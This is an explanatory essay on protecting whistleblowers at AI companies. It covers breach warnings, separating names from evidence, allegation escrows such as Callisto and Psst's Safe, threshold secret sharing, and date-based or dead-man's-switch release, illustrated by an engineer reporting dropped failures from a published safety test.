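The SEC's decision to stop storing return copies of test filings is the best model for an AI office, because a thief can't steal copies the agency doesn't keep. The office should keep all evidence out of email. An official who needs to tell a colleague about the 14 failures can send a case number, which the colleague can use to look up the letter in a system that fewer people can open.

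Deletion limits how much an intruder finds on arrival. If CISA had deleted its chemical-security files when the programme lapsed, the intruder would have had nothing to look for six months later. Deletion does much less against an intruder who stays, because someone who reads an inbox for 21 months sees each message as it arrives. The EDGAR hackers needed only six minutes. The office therefore also has to watch for unusual access, which Microsoft was the first to notice in the OCC's case.

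Public bodies have legal duties to keep records, so officials can't delete material just because it worries them. The law creating the office should set the deletion dates. It might require the office to delete copied evidence when a case closes and keep only the finding, the hashes and the log of decisions. Some whistleblowers would need a receipt for a retaliation claim years later, but they or their lawyers can keep it.

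### Keeping names apart from evidence

The office could file the engineer's report under a number and store the engineer's name in a separate system, with different staff and a different encryption key. A thief who copied the case files would then need a second break-in to get the name. It is safer still if only the engineer's lawyer has the name.

But the Pipeline notebook shows the limit of this, and the engineer's pointer to a folder has the same weakness, because only six people can open that folder. The office should therefore protect the pointer as carefully as the name, and give most of its staff a summary that says only that a developer may have left failures out of a published test. Anyone who shows evidence to the company should first consider what it would reveal to someone who knows the whole team.

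### Warning people after a breach

| Body | When it learned of the problem | When it told the public or the people affected |
|---|---|---|
| SEC | 2016 | September 2017 |
| UK Ministry of Defence | August 2023 | July 2025 |
| CISA | 26 January 2024 | Letters dated 20 June 2024, 146 days later |
| OCC | 11 February 2025 | Brief public notice after 15 days; letter to banks after 62 |

Clayton (2019) writes in *Statement on EDGAR Hacking Enforcement Action* that he first learned of the 2016 intrusion in August 2017, after he had become the SEC's chairman. In *Senate Hearing 115-134* (U.S. Senate), the Senate Banking Committee's chairman complained that the agency had not even told all of its own commissioners. The OCC (2025) first reported a breach of a "limited number" of email accounts, with no sign of any effect on the financial sector, but six weeks later it called the same breach a major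 incident.

Investigators often need weeks to work out what a thief took, so an early notice may be wrong. But a whistleblower whose letter is in the stolen files can't wait for a complete one, because they need to call a lawyer and save their own performance reviews before their employer hears about the letter. The office should send a warning within a day, even if it can say only that someone may have read the letter.

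The British government obtained a court order forbidding anyone to report the leak because it feared that the Taliban would look for the spreadsheet if they learned it existed. A later official review found that the list was unlikely to have added much to the danger for the people on it. But for nearly two years, most of those people could not take precautions because nobody had told them about the leak. An AI office could warn whistleblowers privately without announcing what had leaked.

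A public body can notify people affected by a breach only if it has a way to reach them. CISA had never collected contact details for the people it vetted, so it asked their employers to pass on the notice. That was awkward for chemical companies' staff, but it would be disastrous for a whistleblower because it could reveal to their employer that they had made a report. A message in the anonymous inbox avoids this risk if the whistleblower still checks it, but a lawyer's address is more reliable.

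The company also needs to know if a thief may have its code or login details, but notifying only that company would reveal that somebody there has made a report. The office could warn the whistleblower first and, a day later, send every frontier developer the same general warning to change their passwords.

Existing American rules are a poor fit for a reporting office, which might hold only a few dozen names in its first year. CISA had to notify people because its breach met a threshold of 100,000 people's personal details exposed. An agency can also declare a major incident because of the harm a breach may cause, as the OCC did, but that relies on the judgement of an agency the breach has just embarrassed. A reporting office's own rules should require a warning when a breach exposes even one name.

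## Can a report be held in escrow until a condition is met?

The engineer with the 14 dropped failures may not want any office to read the report yet. In escrow, somebody stores the report sealed and releases it only when a stated condition is met, such as a colleague filing a matching report, a certain date arriving, or the engineer no longer answering messages.

Any of these conditions can release a report too early, too late or not at all, so escrow is reasonable for a short statement of what happened and where the records are, but bad for the records themselves.

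### The fear of going first

*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) begins with the example of sexual harassment. Other victims often come forward once somebody has made an accusation. But the first accuser faces the response alone and can't know whether anyone will follow, and if every victim waits for another to go first, nobody reports.

In an allegation escrow, a trusted agent holds each complaint and forwards nothing until an agreed number of people have accused the same person. Depositors don't know whether their complaint is the first or the one that triggers the release. The complaints are more credible than a series of public ones, because people who haven't heard an earlier accusation can't be copying it. If two engineers separately wrote that the company had dropped 14 of 50 runs, it would be hard to dismiss the claim as one disgruntled employee's.

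The drawback is that some complaints never come out. Ayres and Unkovic want depositors to stay free to report on their own at any time, and they warn that an escrow could do harm if it attracts people who would otherwise have complained openly. They give the example of Nebraska, which used to let people in civil lawsuits put settlement offers in escrow, where they stayed secret unless the two sides' offers overlapped. Litigants deposited 252 offers, but only one case settled this way, apparently because most offers had no counterpart from the other side.

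### Splitting a key between several people

An agent who can open all the deposits can also leak them, or obey a court order to hand them over. Threshold secret sharing reduces this danger by splitting the key to a file into shares, so that nobody can open the file until a chosen number of people combine theirs. Callisto, an American nonprofit that matches reports of sexual assault, uses this method. In *Callisto*, Rajan, Qin and colleagues (2018) explain the method using points on a line.

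Suppose the key is the number 5, and the engineer wants any two of three parties to be able to recover it. The engineer picks a random number, say 3, and uses the formula f(x) = 5 + 3x modulo 17, where "modulo 17" means keeping the remainder after dividing by 17. A lawyer gets f(1) = 8, a nonprofit gets f(2) = 11, and a university gets f(3) = 14.

Any two of them can work backwards to the key. The lawyer's and the nonprofit's shares are one step apart and differ by 3, so the line rises by 3 at each step, and one step back from the lawyer's 8 is the key, 5. The lawyer's and the university's shares differ by 6 over two steps, which gives the same line and key. The nonprofit and the university can go back two steps from the nonprofit's 11, which also gives 5.

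The lawyer alone learns nothing about the key from the 8, because every key from 0 to 16 fits it equally well. The key could be 5 with a rise of 3, 0 with a rise of 8, or 12 with a rise of 13 (12 + 13 = 25, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17). Callisto uses a 78-digit prime in place of 17, so nobody can try all the possibilities.

If each of the three had a 2% chance of leaking their share in a given year, and the leaks were independent, the chance of at least two leaking would be about 0.12%, compared with 2% for a single holder of the whole key. The engineer could still recover the file if one share went missing. But the risks are not independent if all three use the same cloud service or answer to the same court.

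### How Callisto matches reports

In the design that Rajan and colleagues describe, a report goes through these steps:

1. The user writes an account and identifies the accused by a phone number, email address or social media page.
2. The user's browser sends a disguised version of that identifier to a key server and gets back a random-looking number. The same identifier always produces the same number, but the server can't tell which identifier it was.
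3. The browser turns the number into a line that hides a key, as in the example above, and takes one point on it. Two users who name the same person get different points on the same line. A user who files twice from one account gets the same point twice, which is not enough to recover the key.
4. The browser encrypts the account and sends it to Callisto's database with the point, which only Callisto's lawyers can decrypt, and a tag for matching.
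5. When two tags match, a Callisto lawyer assigns each user a counsellor, who is an outside lawyer. The counsellor combines the points, reads the account and contacts the user.

Callisto's staff never hold a key to the accounts, so a court can't make them decrypt anything. The counsellors can read matched accounts, but attorney–client privilege should protect those.

Users still have to trust their own devices, the counsellors and the key server. Callisto splits the server's secret between two machines, because an attacker who obtained it could test likely names until one matched an entry in the database. An AI escrow would be especially easy to attack this way if it matched reports by company name alone, because there are only about five frontier developers to try.

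Students who visited Callisto's website were five times as likely to report an assault as those who did not, according to the nonprofit's figures. The average delay before reporting fell from 11 months to 4. Some of this difference is probably because students already thinking about reporting had more reason to visit. Only about 10% to 15% of the records in the campus system had a match.

Callisto no longer depends on universities to adopt it. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger (2026) explain that anyone with an American university email address has been able to use it since October 2023. They also report that assailants often enter their own details, so counsellors begin by checking that each report is genuine. Callisto refuses attachments because some people uploaded terabytes of data to run up its costs.

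### Secure allegation escrows

Callisto's users have to trust one organisation. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) proposes dividing the escrow role among several organisations with different interests, preferably in different countries. An attacker would have to control a majority of them, such as five out of nine, to read a report early.

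Employees first prove who they are and register with all the organisations, ideally when they join the company, so that registering doesn't suggest they have something to report. Each employee receives one-time passes. To file a report, the employee connects through Tor and uses a pass, which proves that a registered person sent the report without showing which one. Each organisation holds only a share of the information needed to read the report or identify its sender. When enough reports match, the organisations combine their shares and send the reports and their senders' names to an agreed authority.

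Each person chooses how large the group must be before their own report comes out. If three people with matching reports choose 2, 3 and 5, no reports come out, because the group is too small for the person who chose 5, and the two people left are too few for the person who chose 3. If a fourth person chooses 3, the reports with thresholds of 2, 3 and 3 come out together, and the one with a threshold of 5 stays sealed.

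Arun and colleagues tested a prototype on up to nine servers in places as far apart as Virginia, São Paulo and Mumbai, with a million allegations already in the database. Registering took tens of seconds, which is fast enough for something people do every few months, and having 60 simulated users register at once made little difference. Because the test used no real users, it can't show whether a frightened employee would trust the system.

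Rajan and colleagues doubt that people would. They argue that it is hard to hold a group of organisations accountable, and that whoever registers the users learns who might report. Registering all new staff would largely solve the second problem, but would require the company's cooperation or a law.

Koti, Kukkala and Patra (2022), in *You Share Because We Care*, found that the organisations can see each report's threshold, and sometimes which reports match before their release, and that an attacker could exploit both. They designed a replacement that hides this information, blocks duplicate reports and lets people withdraw. It needs more computation as reports accumulate, which could be a problem for a system with a million allegations. An AI escrow might hold a few hundred, so it could handle the extra computation this privacy requires.

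### Psst's store for AI and technology workers

Psst, a nonprofit that gives whistleblowers free legal help, runs an online repository called the Safe. It describes the Safe as a form of information escrow, particularly for concerns about AI and unethical company practices. TIME (2025) reported its launch that January for technology and government insiders. AIWI's *Psst.org* lists the service as open to current and former technology workers worldwide.

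The depositor describes the concern and then chooses one of three options, which Psst sets out before the deposit:

- Psst keeps the entry encrypted until it matches another, and then a lawyer gets in touch.
- Psst's lawyers read the entry immediately and offer advice.
- The depositor keeps the entry completely private, with a date stamp, in case they want to act later.

Depositors can tag an entry with their organisation, department and type of concern. According to the terms on Psst's login page, its lawyers compare these tags by hand. If two entries seem to match, a lawyer decrypts both to make sure and then contacts each depositor separately. Psst promises not to tell either depositor who the other is or what they wrote.

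Psst's home page gives a slightly different account, in which depositors can choose to have an entry decrypted after a match. The engineer should assume the login page is right, because users accept its terms by proceeding. A lawyer could therefore read a sealed entry before speaking to the person who wrote it.

Lawyers could also open an entry early, though they promise not to. TIME reported that a lawyer has access to the decryption key and that an adversary could sue Psst to get it. Psst would rely on legal privilege, which is why it asks people who want contact to confirm that they are seeking legal advice. The privilege claim may well succeed in court, but defending it would be hard for an organisation that had five employees when Semafor covered it in *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*.

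A more private version is in development. Trapp's *Selfhood in the Shadows* describes prototypes that a Harvard lab built with Psst in 2025. One splits each encrypted report between independent servers, which send their pieces to the recipient only when another report matches. Another lets people prove where they work without giving their name. It generates a random shopping list, which the employee emails from a work account to a personal one. The company's mail server signs outgoing email, so the signature and the list together prove that the sender has a company account. The company sees only a shopping list, though it could search for such lists if it knew about the tool.

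Psst's *Safe* still describes encrypted matching as a future feature, and its *About US* page advertises for an engineer to build the next version. On the same page, Psst invites people to bring pieces of a puzzle, such as "one line of code that is a red flag". This is risky advice for staff at an AI company, where that line could be a trade secret. It is unclear whether the federal trade secret immunity would cover a deposit that a lawyer might never open, so it is safer to deposit a note of where to find the code.

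### Can six people produce a match?

A match would give the engineer a second witness and someone to share the risk with. The chance of a match depends on how many people know about the problem. The table shows the chance of at least one other deposit if everyone who knows decides independently whether to make one.

| Other people who know | If each has a 1% chance of depositing | If each has a 5% chance | If each has a 10% chance |
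|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 41% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 88% |
| 199 | 86% | over 99% | over 99% |

Only five other people can open the engineer's log folder. One of them may be the manager who dropped the failures, which would cut the 41% chance to 34%. If the engineer insisted on a group of three, the chance would be about 8%, even with all five as possible partners. Arun and colleagues suggest that someone accusing an employer might want a threshold of 50, which is impossible here. Letting people choose their own thresholds can also keep reports sealed unnecessarily. If the engineer chose two and a colleague chose four, the escrow would release neither report, although a fixed threshold of two would have released both.

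Colleagues don't really decide independently. A heated meeting about the missing runs might lead several of them to deposit reports, and a warning about leaks might deter them all.

A match also doesn't keep anyone anonymous in a group this small. If the company learns that two of the six reported the concern, each person's average chance of being a source is one in three, double what it would be with one reporter. The recipient should therefore not reveal how many reports there were.

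The engineer could improve the odds of a match by labelling the deposit with something more people know, such as the title of the published safety report. Only six people can see the dropped runs, but dozens may have worked on the report, and some of them may know of other errors in it. If everyone used the title as their label, a person who had seen a different test misreported would match the engineer. Automatic matching in Arun and colleagues' system also requires identical labels. One engineer might write "loss-of-control test" and another "oversight evaluation", but the published title is the same for everybody.

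Broader labels produce more false matches. For example, a deposit complaining that the report exaggerated the model's coding ability would do little to support the engineer. A lawyer who read both deposits could see this, which is a good reason to keep a person involved.

A false match can also be deliberate. The manager could deposit a fake report and wait to see whether a lawyer calls, since a call would mean that somebody else had reported. Arun and colleagues try to deter this by giving the authority the names of everyone in a match, including anyone who deposited a fake report. That may not deter the manager, who could claim to have been sincerely worried. Lawyers could also call some depositors who have no match, so that a call would be weaker evidence of another report.

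A deposit waiting for a match is unlikely to look like a threat, as long as the engineer doesn't mention it to the company. But a manager who finds out could press the engineer to withdraw it. Callisto lets users delete an entry, which helps people who have made a mistake but also makes this pressure effective. Arun and colleagues' system can't always allow withdrawal, because someone who filed a fake report could use it to remove the evidence.

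### Release on a date

If the condition is a date, the report's release doesn't depend on anyone else coming forward. Ayres and Unkovic compare this to public figures who leave papers in an archive that opens after a set number of years. The papers come out even if the depositor falls ill, loses their nerve or comes under pressure. An employee of an AI company might choose a date after they expect to have left, when the company can no longer dismiss them.

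The main danger is picking the wrong date. If the engineer waited a year, the company's 90-day deletion schedule would have removed the logs long before, but if the report came out too soon, the engineer might not yet have found a lawyer. The engineer could also learn before the release date that the report is wrong. Suppose the engineer deposits it on 16 March for release on 15 April, and learns on 2 April that a software fault really did spoil the 14 runs. If nobody could cancel the escrow, a false accusation would still go out on 15 April.

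If the engineer can cancel the release, however, somebody could threaten them into doing so. A compromise would be to let the engineer add a correction but not delete the original report. The recipient would then see both and could ask why the engineer had changed their mind. A lawyer who knows the engineer could also delay the release after a private conversation, though this means trusting the lawyer's judgement.

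Release dates are harder to enforce with mathematics alone. In 1999 the cryptographer Ron Rivest published a puzzle designed to take about 35 years of continuous computing. Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing. A person or organisation the depositor trusts can release a report on a set date more reliably.

A date can't look like a threat if the company doesn't know about it. But if someone tells a manager "this goes to the Attorney General on 15 April unless you fix it," the company might take that as a fair warning or as an attempt at coercion. Either way, it would have a month to find out who could have written the report.

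### Release when the whistleblower goes silent

A dead man's switch releases a report if the whistleblower stops checking in. Ayres and Unkovic describe a website, Just In Case I Die, that sent a stored message unless the user logged in to stop it. With such a switch, the report still goes out if the whistleblower dies, goes to prison or becomes too ill to act. The switch may also protect the whistleblower, because silencing them would not stop the report.

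But that person has to know about the switch to be deterred, and telling them can sound like blackmail. If the engineer said "the logs go public if anything happens to me", the company could present the engineer as a danger instead of a witness. Asking for something in return is worse, because under US federal law it is a crime to demand money or anything else of value for not informing on a violation of federal law.

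False triggers are likely over a long period. Suppose the engineer must check in weekly and has a 1% chance of missing each check-in because of a holiday, a lost phone or a hospital stay. Over two years, the chance of at least one miss is about 65%. Requiring three misses in a row would prevent most accidental releases, but a long illness could still cause one, so the service should call the engineer and a trusted friend before sending anything.

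Somebody could also set off the switch on purpose. If a foreign state believed that an engineer's switch would publish an AI company's model weights, it would have a reason to detain the engineer or block their internet access. A switch that holds dangerous material can put its owner in more danger. A captor who wants the report to stay hidden can instead force the owner to keep checking in.

A lawyer with written instructions is a better choice for most AI employees, who are more likely to lose their jobs than to disappear. The lawyer can tell whether an employee has missed an email or been arrested.

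### How the unredacted US cables got out

WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, posted an encrypted file called "insurance" in July 2010. Many people assumed it would release the password if its founder, Julian Assange, was arrested or killed. This approach can go wrong, as it did with a different encrypted file.

That year, WikiLeaks shared about 251,000 US diplomatic cables with several newspapers. Assange gave the Guardian journalist David Leigh the password to an encrypted copy. The newspapers published selected cables and removed the names of people who might be in danger. Meanwhile, the encrypted file began to circulate online among copies of WikiLeaks' archives.

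In February 2011 Leigh and a colleague published a book about WikiLeaks that included the full password. The Guardian said Assange had called the password temporary, while WikiLeaks blamed the newspaper for printing it. For months, few people realised that the password opened a file anyone could download. German press reports in late August led others to make the connection, and on 2 September WikiLeaks published the complete, unredacted cables itself.

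The cables named people who had spoken to American diplomats in confidence. Argaw Ashine, an Ethiopian journalist named in one of them, fled the country that month after officials questioned him about his source.

The encryption was sound and the password was long, but strangers already had the file, so a single mistake with the password exposed all its contents. WikiLeaks could have changed the password on its own copy, but the old password would still have opened everyone else's.

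### Pointers in escrow, never weights

An escrow should hold only the allegation and pointers to the evidence, never weights, code or other secrets. If an encrypted checkpoint began circulating, no court or company could retrieve every copy before somebody obtained the key. Splitting the key into shares makes this less likely, but a leak still couldn't be undone. Opening a pointer early could expose the engineer who filed the report, but it would not help anyone build or steal a model.

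The best argument for putting the full evidence in escrow is that the company may delete the logs while a deposit waits months for a match. Hashes held by an outsider could help reveal the loss, but the best protection is a deadline well before the deletion date.

An escrow can enforce much of this in the same way as a reporting office, by accepting only short typed messages. The engineer's deposit might look like this:

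For example, a depositor could label a sealed report with the company's name and the title of its 3 March safety report. The sealed text would be a short report to the Attorney General, including the location of the logs. The depositor would instruct the escrow holder to contact the depositor's lawyer if another deposit concerns the same safety report, or if there is no match by 15 April.

The label contains only what a reader of the public report would already know, so it reveals little if someone sees it before a match. Psst's three options don't include a date, so an engineer using the Safe would have to set a reminder and ask for a lawyer on 15 April. That would leave 25 days before the company's servers began deleting the logs.
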